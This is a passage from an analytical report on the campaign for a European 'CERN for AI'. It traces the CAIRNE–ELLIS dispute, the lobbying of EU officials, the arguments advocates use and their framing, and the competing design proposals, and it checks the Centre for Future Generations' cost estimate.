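In late 2020 the European Commission launched networks of excellence centres, some run by CAIRNE's researchers and others by ELLIS's. It did not build the lighthouse centre, but in a funding call for 2022 it asked these networks to develop a "lighthouse" by gathering Europe's best teams in a "strongly connected virtual institute". Three years later it also described RAISE as a virtual institute.

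### Support in Parliament

The idea won its most visible political support in March 2021, at a European Parliament hearing on the coming AI rules. Khalil Rouhana, deputy director-general of DG CONNECT, said that the EU would invest in several "lighthouses of AI research", according to Science|Business' *Call for a ‘CERN for AI’ as Parliament hears warnings* (2021). Jörgen Warborn, a centre-right member from Sweden, answered that the EU should commit to a CERN for AI in Europe's most competitive AI region. He estimated that the United States invested €25 billion a year in AI, China €10 billion and Europe about €2 billion, and argued that Europe would achieve more by concentrating its money. Volker Markl, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin, agreed that decentralised projects could not reach economies of scale.

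CAIRNE had begun approaching members of the Parliament in December 2019, and a critic of the plan told Rüland that Hoos had contacted several of them. She therefore credits parliamentary lobbying with this result. Without interviews with the members, it is hard to know whether CAIRNE persuaded them or found people who already agreed. Their support also had limits, because the Commission drafts the proposals and its officials wanted several centres. And Warborn's rule for choosing the site could have pleased at most one of the nine governments that had endorsed CAIRNE's plan.

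Both sides kept campaigning for their own version of a "lighthouse" centre for AI. In September 2021 Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, described a single-site lighthouse to an EU conference, with a Commission official and a member of the Parliament on the panel. *Towards a "European Lighthouse for AI"* describes a centre with powerful computers, large test halls, offices, accommodation and sports facilities (Krüger, 2021). ELLIS was presenting members of the Parliament with its own plan for a lighthouse with several sites (ELLIS Alicante, 2022). One CAIRNE member complained to Rüland that a "distributed lighthouse" was an oxymoron. An ELLIS member liked the image because, in their view, lighthouses are attractive and visible but only guide ships to the harbour, while everything important happens in the society around them.

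CAIRNE also tried to expand into neighbouring fields, mainly through the AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA), a partnership that the Commission launched in 2021 to bring these communities together with industry. People involved gave Rüland three reasons why this achieved little: officials there tended to ignore ideas that were not already policy, each community was busy with its own projects, and prominent ELLIS members who also belonged to ADRA argued against the plan.

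### ChatGPT, a petition and a moonshot

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was the kind of shock that can open a policy window. Hoos called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957. One ADRA member compared the Commission to a rabbit in the headlights. Prominent researchers asked officials why they had not planned for large language models in the EU's research programme. The officials replied that the researchers should have warned them, but the researchers had been just as surprised.

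In Kingdon's terms, CAIRNE had a solution ready, but its founders had designed it for a different problem. They wanted the hub to unite a fragmented field and cover every branch of AI, but policymakers were now worried that Europe had no rival to one American product. In June 2023 CAIRNE adjusted its case in *AI made in Europe*, arguing that Europe lacked the "massive, unified and AI-specific" computing infrastructure it needed to lead in AI, and asking for immediate investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like).

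Hoos, who had recently won a prestigious research chair in Germany, became the campaign's spokesman and used the attention to give many newspaper interviews. In an October 2023 opinion piece, Hoos and Irgens blamed the Commission for returning its AI money to the member states through "a plethora of modest investments". This media work made the proposal known outside the field, but the Commission did not draft anything in response.

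LAION, a non-profit that builds open AI datasets and models, had started a separate campaign. On 29 March 2023, in *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a public computing facility "analogous to the CERN project", with at least 100,000 AI chips. Researchers would use it to train models that anyone could download, and specialists would study dangerous developments in safety laboratories with security levels like those of biology laboratories. They offered this as an alternative to slowing AI research, which others were demanding that spring.

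The petition was another attempt at mobilisation, and it failed. It collected 3,627 signatures in three months, but openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records that the organiser never handed it in. LAION had not coordinated the petition with CAIRNE. A LAION member explained to Rüland that the organisation wanted research to focus on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and thought CAIRNE had not fully accepted their importance.

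On 7 November 2023 CAIRNE and euRobotics, an association of roboticists and robotics companies, proposed a "moonshot" to give Europeans trustworthy alternatives to the generative AI systems that others had built by the end of the decade. Their *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the public cost at roughly €100 billion between 2024 and 2029 and includes a CERN for AI as the central organisation. They compared the annual cost, about €16.7 billion, to a tenth of the EU's budget, twelve times CERN's and 73 per cent of NASA's. Four years earlier CAIRNE had estimated that keeping Europe at the forefront of AI research would take about €1 billion a year. The moonshot was a much larger undertaking, aimed at usable products, but the three-page proposal does not explain how the two associations arrived at the total.

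The researchers promoted the idea to an invited audience of 100 at an event in Brussels on 11 April 2024. The programme in CAIRNE's *Europe’s Moonshot Ambitions for AI* lists Axel Voss, a prominent German member of the European Parliament, and speakers from EuroHPC and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Rüland found that the researchers stepped up their work before the European elections that June and used the CERN label less, because one of those involved thought criticism had "tainted" it.

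Responses were mixed. CEPS endorsed the moonshot, which Rüland takes as a sign that the campaign was at last reaching new supporters. But CEPS (2024) wrote that a CERN for AI would be possible only "over a longer timeframe", after the Commission had brought its existing AI programmes together. Naudé, an economist, called the plan a sign of a mediocre industry's desperation and objected to asking taxpayers for a "lifeline". That April, the Commission's scientific advisers adopted the phrase "CERN for AI" but used it for a distributed institute, which CAIRNE had been arguing against.

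### ELLIS's case against a single site

ELLIS published its plan on 24 April 2018, two months before CAIRNE's launch. The plan's signatories disagreed with CAIRNE about what Europe lacked. "There is no shortage of funding for AI research", they wrote in ELLIS (2018), but it was "extremely hard to attract outstanding researchers". American companies were continuously trying to recruit Europe's best people by offering higher salaries and considerable freedom.

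They therefore proposed an intergovernmental organisation modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which by then had sites in several countries. It would set up laboratories where Europe's best machine-learning groups already worked. Each laboratory would need about €100 million for infrastructure and a yearly budget rising to €30 million over ten years. The host countries would pay for the facilities. Researchers from other countries would choose the senior staff, so that nobody could get a post through national connections.

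*Ambitious multi-centric European AI lighthouse moving forward* set out the ELLIS network's objections to a central site. ELLIS argued that AI research, unlike particle physics, does not depend on a unique physical installation, that a central institute might isolate researchers from the companies, public services and citizens who are supposed to benefit, and that existing centres can respond faster than a new one. Above all, ELLIS thought a single site would most likely absorb much of the EU's funding "but not the talent". Researchers at Europe's best centres would then have less money and might leave for the United States, which would make the original problem worse.

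The last argument is serious, and CAIRNE could only partly answer it. The hub would have no permanent scientists, so it would not take people away from their universities for good. But it would still need money for grants, buildings and computers, and CAIRNE could not promise that this money would not come out of existing research funding.

The argument about installations holds for computers, because a researcher in Lisbon can use one in Finland, so even a very large computer does not require a campus. But Slusallek told Rüland that hardware was the founders' secondary reason. Their main one was to bring Europe's leading researchers together in one place so that they would agree on priorities. It is harder to settle whether that requires a building.

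By early 2022, ELLIS had 34 local units, which had committed more than €300 million of their own money. Each unit had to invest at least €1.5 million a year for five years. ELLIS could grow one university at a time, while the hub needed a major decision from governments before it could begin.

The two groups also disagreed about which research to support. ELLIS wanted to concentrate on machine learning, while CAIRNE wanted to fund all of AI, including automated reasoning, in which programs draw logical conclusions. Both positions were defensible in 2018, but ChatGPT, a product of machine learning, later made ELLIS's choice look better.

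### A failed alliance

After CAIRNE's launch, the groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals and treat them as complementary. When the Commission invited bids for the networks of excellence centres in 2019, they discussed a joint bid. Only CAIRNE has published a detailed account of the talks. According to its newsletter, ELLIS asked for equal representation, and CAIRNE agreed on condition that the project kept a visible focus on "human-centred" AI and that CAIRNE led or co-led it. ELLIS then proposed running one part of CAIRNE's project with its own budget. CAIRNE accepted on 14 September, and ELLIS withdrew the offer five days later. ELLIS explained much later that it had wanted similar arrangements in several projects but could not get them. The two sides submitted separate bids, and ELLIS's won €12 million.

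Rüland explains ELLIS's resistance largely as a turf battle. A consultant told her that ELLIS would "give themselves up" by supporting a single centre, since it already saw itself as a decentralised CERN for AI. This is probably partly true, but it is an outsider's opinion about motives and does not weaken ELLIS's arguments. CAIRNE also had interests at stake, since it preferred to have its own research clusters form the network around the hub.

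Slusallek said the disagreement put policymakers off because it signalled uncertainty. The physicists who planned CERN had quarrelled too, but Bohr and his allies eventually joined because they did not want to be left out. ELLIS, however, had a working organisation, its own money and a growing share of EU grants, so it would lose very little by staying out of CAIRNE's hub.

### What the officials wanted

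An official at DG CONNECT told Rüland that CAIRNE's advocacy lacked "evidence" and "facts". An interviewee from ADRA and euRobotics thought it needed a cost-benefit analysis, which is "very difficult to put together" for academics who have never done one. The moonshot had the same weakness. CERN's planners had dealt with this problem by first asking governments for a small sum to pay for designs and estimates. CAIRNE and euRobotics named the full price before anyone had done that work.

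The official also objected to the assumption that the Commission should pay, saying "it cannot always be the Commission." ELLIS was open to private funding, but CAIRNE insisted that a CERN for AI be public and ideally wanted the Commission to fund it. That put CAIRNE closer to DG Research and Innovation than to DG CONNECT in the departments' dispute over public funding. EuroHPC also had a say, so the advocates would have needed all three bodies to agree on a plan, but a consultant told Rüland that the two departments "fundamentally disagree" about what to do with AI. Rüland recommends bringing AI research together in one part of the Commission, or at least coordinating the departments better.

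A single site also conflicted with how the EU usually spends research money. "This is not how Europe works", said the interviewee from ADRA and euRobotics, who explained that the Commission tries to bring weaker member states up to the level of stronger ones and that choosing one country for a large facility always causes it trouble. *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (Science|Business, 2024) cited a Commission source who gave a similar reason in April 2024 and added that AI was an especially sensitive field. Small, scattered grants may have failed to produce a European competitor, as Hoos and Irgens argued, but they also kept many governments content, and the Commission needs those governments to approve its budget. The advocates were asking officials to admit that their strategy had failed and to replace it with one that most member states had reason to dislike.

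### Part-time lobbyists

CAIRNE's founders were professors and university managers who did this work as volunteers. Slusallek had trouble finding the right people to talk to in the Commission. Hoos considered the media crucial, while another member thought direct contact with policymakers was much more important. Rüland concludes that CAIRNE relied mostly on the media and mobilisation. She suggests that scientists with so little time hire consultants with lobbying experience.

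Inexperience probably explains less than she suggests. By December 2019, CAIRNE had a headquarters in The Hague and offices in three other cities. Its advisory board included Robert-Jan Smits, the Commission's former director-general for research, whom it expected to advise it on dealing with the Commission. Its founders had also met Vestager by then. They had access to the top of the Commission, but they had neither a costed plan nor the support of their own field.

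### Did the campaign succeed?

Rüland changed her answer while working on the study. In an early conference abstract, she wrote that three scientific associations had "succeeded in putting their proposal" on the EU's agenda by using their expertise and reputation and by appealing to European values. By July 2024, in another conference abstract, she credited only CAIRNE, and only with reaching the informal agenda. She now mostly explained why the proposal had failed to reach the formal agenda, and the final article keeps this version.

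The difference is largely in how "agenda" is defined. The White Paper and Warborn's speech show that the campaign succeeded if the informal agenda counts, but how far it still had to go if only the formal one does. The article supports the modest conclusion that a good reputation and an appeal to European values can get officials and politicians to talk about an expensive laboratory. Advocates who read only the early abstract might conclude that these are enough to get the laboratory onto the agenda.

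In a later summary for other advocates, Rüland says that CAIRNE's lobbying worked and that mobilising researchers, think tanks and the public was probably its most important strategy. This is hard to reconcile with her finding that the main obstacle was CAIRNE's failure to win over other researchers. Mobilisation attracted attention and thousands of signatures, mostly from scientists and technologists, but several leading AI researchers still opposed a central site.

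Rüland finished collecting her data in February 2024. When von der Leyen compared her proposed research council to CERN that July, Rüland could not tell whether the idea was about to reach the formal agenda or whether von der Leyen was appeasing critics of her AI policy.

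## Which arguments do advocates use, and does the comparison with CERN help them?

Von der Leyen could compare her research council to CERN without adopting CAIRNE's plan because people were already using the name for quite different institutions. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name, according to a reply posted under *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*. Advocates want different things partly because they start from different arguments, six of which are common.

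### Catching up with the United States and China

In October 2024 Bálint Pataki and Max Reddel made the economic case in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*. They argued that AI will make workers more productive, but the best chips cost more than any one European company or country can afford, so Europe must pool its money or miss the next technology boom, "just like it missed the last one". They estimated that a world-class AI developer would cost €30 to €35 billion over three years, about a third of what Horizon Europe spends in seven.

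This argument suits politicians responsible for economic growth. The think tank aimed another article, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, at two incoming Commission vice-presidents, Stéphane Séjourné and Henna Virkkunen, and raised the prospect of a "multi-trillion euro market share". Emmanuel Macron told a Paris conference in December 2026 that "we can win this race", according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* in Hürriyet Daily News.

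The obvious objection is that Europe would have too little money to compete. The proposed €35 billion over three years is less than €12 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) calls this objection defeatism. It replies that Stargate, a $100 billion American data-centre venture, had not yet secured its funding, and that a change in how the field worked was giving newcomers an opening. Nearly two years later, the EU's envoy for industrial AI still thought Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The envoy called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. Politicians can therefore agree that Europe is behind but conclude that it needs less regulation rather than a laboratory.

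### Sovereignty

Europe would be sovereign in the advocates' sense if it had usable models of its own, even if they trailed the leading ones. In a 2023 statement that Rüland quotes, CAIRNE warned that "technological dependence quickly and necessarily leads to economic and geopolitical dependence". The fear is that a few foreign companies could raise their prices or withdraw their services, and Europeans would have no alternative.

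Commission officials know the language of sovereignty well, since their own AI strategy documents use it often. In those documents, "sovereignty" covers computing capacity, data storage and skilled people as well as models. Governments use the term too, and Telecompaper describes EFAI as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

However, a European laboratory might only replace one dependence with another, because it would train its models mostly on chips that American companies design. CAIRNE's "necessarily" is also too strong. Dependence is most dangerous when there is no second supplier, and a foreign developer cannot take back a downloadable model that Europeans already run on their own machines.

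### European values

CAIRNE and euRobotics argued in their moonshot proposal that European values are "markedly different from those of other countries" in areas such as healthcare, education and law enforcement. Hoos has said that the power of American technology companies is damaging Europe's value system. This appeal to values works best with people who think the EU's global influence comes from its standards, including the officials behind its AI ethics guidelines.

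But the EU can impose its standards by law on any model sold in Europe, whoever built it. CAIRNE answers that regulation alone will not make Europe a leader in AI, which repeats the catching-up argument. A better answer would be that even a law that forbids models to discriminate cannot make anyone train one that is good at Estonian. Europeans would still have to agree on what their values are. CAIRNE and euRobotics promised models that would respect cultural differences within Europe, so they evidently did not expect one set of values to suit everyone.

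### Democratic control

In its reply to the 2020 White Paper, CAIRNE compared AI to the sequencing of the human genome in the 1990s and argued that both had consequences too far-reaching to leave to industry. It still asks for "publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure" on its *CERN for AI* page. *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (Kettmaier, 2026) goes further and describes a European CERN for AI as a kind of constitution, written in infrastructure, that would settle who owns what and who governs what. This argument is suited to legislators and citizens' groups who distrust large technology companies.

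*The National Security Case for Public AI*, an American proposal, defines public AI, as quoted in Lockwood's notes, as publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and model development, together with regulation like that of a public utility. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, objects in *A critique of the call for public AI* that most papers of this kind take the government's point of view and rely on ideas "six months out of date". If governments move as slowly as Lockwood thinks, they could own a laboratory and still have no influence on the technology.

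Public ownership does not guarantee democratic control. CERN's member states send delegates to its council, but voters have hardly any say in which particles CERN looks for.

### Europe's record

CAIRNE and Hoos often mention CERN together with Airbus and the European Space Agency to show that Europe can run large technical projects and compete with the United States. The argument is useful for persuading people who like the idea of a laboratory but doubt that Europeans could manage one.

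Rüland cites CERN, the European Space Agency and Airbus as evidence that the EU has a record of managing such projects. But none of the three is an EU body. CERN and the space agency each have their own treaty, and Airbus is a company. The list also includes only successes, and omits the Human Brain Project, which the EU did fund and which was closer to AI than any of them. Airbus may be the most relevant example for a developer of commercial models, because it had to win customers from an established American rival, but it is rarely what advocates of open science have in mind.

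### Fair access for scientists

In a 2017 passage that Machinocene's *CERN for AI* quotes, Marcus wrote, "I look with envy at my peers in high-energy physics". Physicists at a small university can work on the world's best accelerator, while AI researchers there may struggle even to run a frontier model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that grants sometimes pay for training a model but seldom for running it afterwards, so even models that anyone may download stay "inert for most users", who lack the equipment to run them.

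Universities and DG Research and Innovation are the natural audience for the argument about access to computing power. Critics can reply that governments could enlarge EuroHPC or buy computing time from cloud companies instead of founding a new institution. Voters are also hard to persuade, because most of them will never need a supercomputer.

### How the argument changes the institution

An advocate who wins with one of these arguments may get an institution that does little for the others.

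| Argument | Institution that follows from it | How to tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | A large model developer, probably with private partners | Its models win customers |
| Sovereignty | A competitive developer whose models and computers Europeans control | Services keep running if a foreign supplier withdraws |
| European values | A developer that sets its own standards for data and behaviour | Its models suit European laws and languages |
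| Democratic control | A publicly owned body | Elected representatives can change its priorities |
| Europe's record | Any large joint project | Depends on the project |
| Fair access | Shared compute, with staff to help users | Researchers get the machine time they need |

The arguments for sovereignty and access conflict most directly. A facility for scientists divides its chips among hundreds of projects, but training a single frontier model may require most of them for months. Scientists will want the finished model published, but a laboratory meant to give European industry an advantage would have a reason to keep it private, because American and Chinese companies could also use a published model.

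Governments can still mix the two. The partners in EFAI present it as sovereign AI, but Libnanews reports that they are setting it up as a non-profit research laboratory. Pataki and Reddel wanted private companies to develop the models and democratic governments to supply "principles of trust and longer-term economic thinking". On Friends of Europe's podcast *A "watershed" moment*, Aaron Maniam, a fellow at the same think tank, also favoured a public-private structure.

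### What the name offers

People who disagreed about the plan told Rüland that CERN was a powerful brand. An advocate who says "CERN" does not have to explain that many countries would share the cost or that the science would be ambitious. The name also has moral prestige. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes CERN as "the post-war ideal of science beyond borders".

The comparison with CERN also suggests that a laboratory could keep talented researchers in Europe. Rüland lists a 2022 interview that Hoos gave to the German newspaper Die Welt under the title "Too Much Talent is Being Lost in Europe". CERN gave European physicists a machine worth staying for, but it is uncertain whether an AI laboratory would give researchers a similar reason to stay, given what AI companies can offer them.

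The name's vagueness is also useful. In *AI is Like…*, a LawAI review of 55 analogies for AI, Matthijs Maas notes that people with different aims can unite behind an ambiguous term without agreeing on what it means. This helps a campaign collect signatures but causes problems when the project needs a budget.

### Where the comparison fails

An ELLIS member and an official at DG CONNECT called the CERN name "misleading", since AI research does not depend on one installation. CERN's own practice supports them. Its accelerators are near Geneva, but its data analysis, the part of its work that most resembles AI research, is shared among well over a hundred computing centres around the world. Training one very large model is a partial exception because it works best when thousands of chips are close together, but that requires a big data centre, not a campus.

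Critics also told Rüland that the political conditions that helped CERN no longer apply. The United States backed CERN, but today's advocates promise to end Europe's dependence on American suppliers, so they can hardly expect the same support.

Companies' lead in AI is a bigger difference. In October 2026 CERN agreed to a partnership with the French AI company Mistral, which CERN presented as a way to speed up AI for science. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they signed a statement of intent to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions. They did not disclose a budget. Even the laboratory that advocates want to imitate has turned to a company for AI expertise. But Mistral also needs CERN's data and physicists, so a public institution can contribute a great deal without competing to build the best general model.

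The most serious problem with the CERN comparison is that AI, unlike the physics CERN's founders chose, has direct commercial and military value. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results and keeps it out of military work. Governments that share a frontier AI laboratory might accept neither condition, and would have to decide who may use its models and for what. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has his own version of a CERN for AI, in which developers work together to build safer systems. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the idea has a low "policy readiness level", chiefly because nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

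The first of these objections applies only to a single site, but the last also applies to a network, because a model trained across ten countries is just as valuable to a competitor or an army.

### Was it ever meant to be one site?

CAIRNE replies to the point about computers that it proposed a hub and a network, which is how CERN works too, and never proposed to put everything in one place. Critics who describe the plan as fully centralised are wrong.

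However, CAIRNE weakens its argument for a central site whenever it stresses, as in this reply, how much the network would do. If researchers keep their posts at home and can use the computers remotely, the case for the hub depends on the benefits of meeting in person. Those may be real, and Dieter Kranzlmüller of EuroHPC thought a common "roof" might give the field more community spirit. But visiting fellowships and an annual conference would provide some of the same benefits for much less money than a campus. The molecular biologists had avoided this problem by presenting the network and the central site as steps in one plan.

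CAIRNE also could not stop others from using the comparison with CERN without committing to a central laboratory. When the Commission's scientific advisers used the name "CERN for AI" in 2024 for a distributed institute, CAIRNE complained that they were trying to "sell something as a CERN for AI which clearly is not". In February 2025, von der Leyen described a planned partnership between researchers and companies as "akin to" CERN. Nebojša Nakićenović, one of the advisers, called the partnership "consistent with" their distributed institute, according to Research Professional News' *Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (2025).

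### From "CERN" to "moonshot"

This background helps explain why CAIRNE and euRobotics preferred "moonshot" in the months before the 2024 European elections. Rüland relies on only one person for the claim that the CERN label was "tainted", but the change made sense. "Moonshot" describes a goal and a deadline without specifying where people will work, so it avoids the argument that "CERN" invites about whether AI needs a central facility. It also suited a plan that now included delivering finished AI systems as well as better conditions for research.

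The new name, "moonshot", also had disadvantages. Rüland notes that the term is more common in American research policy than in European, and doubts whether EU officials respond to it. One national government, with its own space agency, ran the original moonshot, so the project is an awkward model for 27 countries that have to share the contracts.

Politicians kept using the old name, as von der Leyen did three months after the moonshot event in Brussels. AI researchers had argued about the name for six years, so it may have had a bad reputation among them but still sounded fresh and impressive to the head of the Commission.

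### Do frames change policy?

Many writers say that metaphors and comparisons influence AI policy, but few have measured the effect. The European Parliament Think Tank (2021) states that describing AI as humanlike affects how people set priorities for its development, but does not test the claim. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects the public's own metaphors for AI, which are evidence of how people perceive AI, not of how policy is made. Maas argues that comparing a proposed AI organisation to CERN or the International Atomic Energy Agency influences which problems people think it should solve and whether they think it feasible. This is plausible and matches the arguments over CAIRNE's hub, but Maas supports it with reasoning rather than an experiment.

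Maas also cites a 2011 experiment that suggests caution about how far a metaphor can change opinions. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" mostly recommended tougher law enforcement. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health, but a majority of them still preferred law enforcement.

Two American studies of AI policy provide better numbers. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, the research that Signé cites, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. He used keywords to sort them into three frames: innovation, ethics and international competition. He then checked whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

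When public messages rose by one standard deviation (a sizeable change for that period), members of Congress posted 22 per cent more than their weekly average. The increase was 20 per cent for messages about innovation alone, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for international competition, but the last two results were not statistically significant. Advocates of a European laboratory often combine the innovation and competition arguments, promising both growth and a victory over China. These results offer some support only for the promise of growth as a way to draw legislators' attention.

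Even that support is limited. Members of Congress posted an average of about seven messages a week about AI, fewer than one of which concerned international competition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Schiff warns that the method cannot prove causation, since an outside event may have prompted both groups to post. Tweeting also requires much less commitment from a politician than funding a laboratory.

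The other study, Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), was an experiment. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information and some received only a description of the think tank. The subjects of the stories included growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Engagement was measured by whether recipients clicked on the links or signed up for an online seminar. Compared with the description alone, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information raised it by 28 per cent. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about the economy among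 legislators of both parties.

The two studies could both be right. Ethical arguments may hold legislators' attention when an advocate writes to them directly, even if the public's ethical concerns do not reach them through social media. If so, advocates could use the values and democratic-control arguments in direct lobbying and keep the economic ones for the press. But this is a guess based on American data that is several years old, and the agreement between parties in the experiment may not have lasted. Schiff has since surveyed 129 state legislators to study how partisanship develops around AI (*How new issues become polarized*).

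The DG CONNECT official complained that CAIRNE lacked "facts", but the experiment suggests that a good story can get a proposal read just as well. Approving a budget is much harder than clicking on a link, though, and an official who has to defend the spending will still ask for the cost-benefit analysis.

Nobody has measured how the name "CERN" affects the reception of an AI proposal. Rüland concludes in her summary for other advocates that it "partly backfired", but she bases this on interviews, mostly with people who had already taken a side. Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly cheaply by sending parliamentary offices the same plan under different names, such as "CERN for AI" and "AI moonshot", and comparing the replies.

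## How did think tanks and scientific advisers turn the idea into detailed designs?

An official who likes the idea of a European AI laboratory can do little with it until someone has worked out what it would do and how much it would cost. The Commission has to enter a figure in a seven-year budget, choose a legal form, and explain why the money would achieve more in the laboratory than elsewhere. CERN's planners had first raised money for this kind of design work, but CAIRNE had not, and other people wrote most of the designs for an AI laboratory in 2024 and 2025.

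In *Towards a European large-scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Andrea Renda, the director of research at CEPS, compared six existing proposals and could list a budget for only three: €100 billion for the moonshot, €10 billion for a European language model and €10 billion for a fund for open digital infrastructure. Renda argued that a plan governments could pay for needs a measurable objective, a reason to prefer it to the alternatives (including leaving AI to companies), a way of running it and a timetable, and wrote that "as of today, none of this is clear".

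### Designs for scientists who use AI

Margrethe Vestager, whom CAIRNE had briefed in 2019, asked the Commission's scientific advisers how the EU could help scientists use AI. They gave their answer to her and Iliana Ivanova, the research commissioner, on 15 April 2024, according to acatech's *We need a new European institute for AI in science* (2024).

In *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence*, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors (2024) recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). It would give researchers at universities and non-profit institutes computing power, cloud storage, well-kept datasets, training and access to specialists from other fields. A separate European AI in Science Council would award grants. The advisers wanted to support researchers in any field, especially fields where AI was still rare, rather than pursue a single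 flagship goal, as Gary Marcus had proposed in 2017.

The advisers cited Rüland's earlier work to explain why the institute could have many sites. They also found that many scholars, including leading AI experts, barely knew how to access the tools Europe already had. Better information might solve that part of the problem without a new institute.

The advisers acknowledged in a Science|Business article, *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, that not everyone agreed with the distributed design. European Interest reported that they repeated their advice after von der Leyen announced her research council that July.

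CERN itself took the advisers' side on this point. In June 2025 it answered a Commission consultation together with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the astronomers' organisation ESO and the materials research centre ILL. Their response, *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), proposes a research council to set the direction and a few centres of excellence, some of them inside "large European research organisations". The centres would work with CAIRNE and ELLIS and use the EU's AI factories, which are computing centres for researchers and start-ups. The four organisations stood to gain from this plan, but they also already had the buildings, staff and international agreements that a new laboratory would have to wait for.

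CAIRNE still wanted a real centre. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, by CESAER, an association of technical universities, presents the principles that CAIRNE drew from its December 2025 report: a treaty, public governance, and independence and stability like CERN's. Hoos and Irgens say in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's own initiatives fall far short of such a centre. A treaty would make the centre less dependent on the Commission, which CAIRNE had once hoped would pay for it.

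### Designs for building AI

In September 2024 the Centre for Future Generations published a design for a public developer of general-purpose AI (systems that can handle many different tasks). The centre thought Europe would lose if it copied American companies, which had more experience and better equipment. It proposed three to ten research programmes on approaches those companies neglected, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safety and methods for finding out what happens inside a model. The laboratory would still train large models, both for their economic value and to give its researchers practice.

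The researchers would work at one site in a city where people from abroad would want to live. The computers would be on one to five separate campuses with plenty of space and clean power. Most of the research would be open, but the most capable models would stay in a secure section with strict checks on staff.

The Centre's 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, adds an organisation chart and a method of choosing research. It borrows the method from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives programme directors money and unusual freedom to commission research from universities and companies. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had recommended this model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, so the Centre could present its plan as a way to carry out his advice.

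Under the blueprint, a programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before experts. An approved programme would last five to seven years. The blueprint predicted that most programmes would fail but argued that one success in ten could justify the rest. At least a quarter of the spending on staff and computing would go to basic research on making AI reliable.

Unlike ARPA, the blueprint includes in-house teams, because building a large model takes people who work together for years and some of the results would be too dangerous to share. Combining these teams with outside programmes also helps politically, because the programmes can spread money over many countries while the sensitive work stays in one place, as in the hub and network design.

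Renda combined the existing proposals into one initiative for science, industry and public services. It would have test sites across Europe, and a small group of entrepreneurial managers would run it.

| Design | Purpose | Structure | Size and cost | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDIRAS, April 2024 | Help scientists in all fields use AI | Distributed institute and a grant-giving council | No budget | Public |
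| CEPS, July 2024 | Trustworthy AI in science, industry and public services by 2035 | Many sites, central management | €100–120 billion over seven years | EU, national governments, foundations, some private money |
| Centre for Future Generations, September 2024 | Invent trustworthy general-purpose AI | One research hub, one to five computing campuses | 3,000 staff; €30–35 billion over three years | Joint EU borrowing, or a mix of EU, national and company money |
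| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | The same, plus applications for society | In-house teams and ARPA-style outside programmes | €30–35 billion over three years | EU, member countries and companies; later also licences and computer rental |
| CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, June 2025 | AI for science | Research council and a few centres | No budget | EU programmes |
| CAIRNE, December 2025 | Independent public AI research | Treaty-based European centre | For comparison, about €100 billion for the 2023 moonshot | Public |

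The proposals differ in structure largely because they differ in purpose. A historian who needs help with a dataset gains little from a campus in another country, so EDIRAS can work from many places. Chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly, so the Centre for Future Generations set a limit of five campuses. Renda considered the proposals he reviewed compatible, and they may be, but they would all need funding. His initiative would cost €14 to €17 billion a year, compared with about €10.5 billion for the Centre's laboratory.

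### What €31.5 billion would buy

The Centre for Future Generations published the assumptions behind its estimate, so anyone can check it. The main item is 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. The Centre thought a laboratory would need about that many to compete with leading companies by 2026. EuroHPC's eight supercomputers had some 32,000 AI chips in total, most of them older.

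| Item | Assumptions | Result (€ billion) | Published figure (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | 13.00 | 13 |
| Connections between chips | 28% and 15% of the chip price | 5.59 | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.58 | 6.5 |
| Electricity | Three years at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year for three years | 4.50 | 4.5 |
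| Other running costs | Lump sum | 1.00 | 1 |
| Total | | 31.53 | 31.5 |

The electricity estimate is based on machines running at 80 per cent of capacity, with cooling and other overheads adding a quarter to their consumption. These two adjustments cancel out, leaving an average of 470 megawatts. The published figure for electricity is too high for these assumptions and the figure for connections is too low, but the errors almost exactly offset each other, so the total is right.

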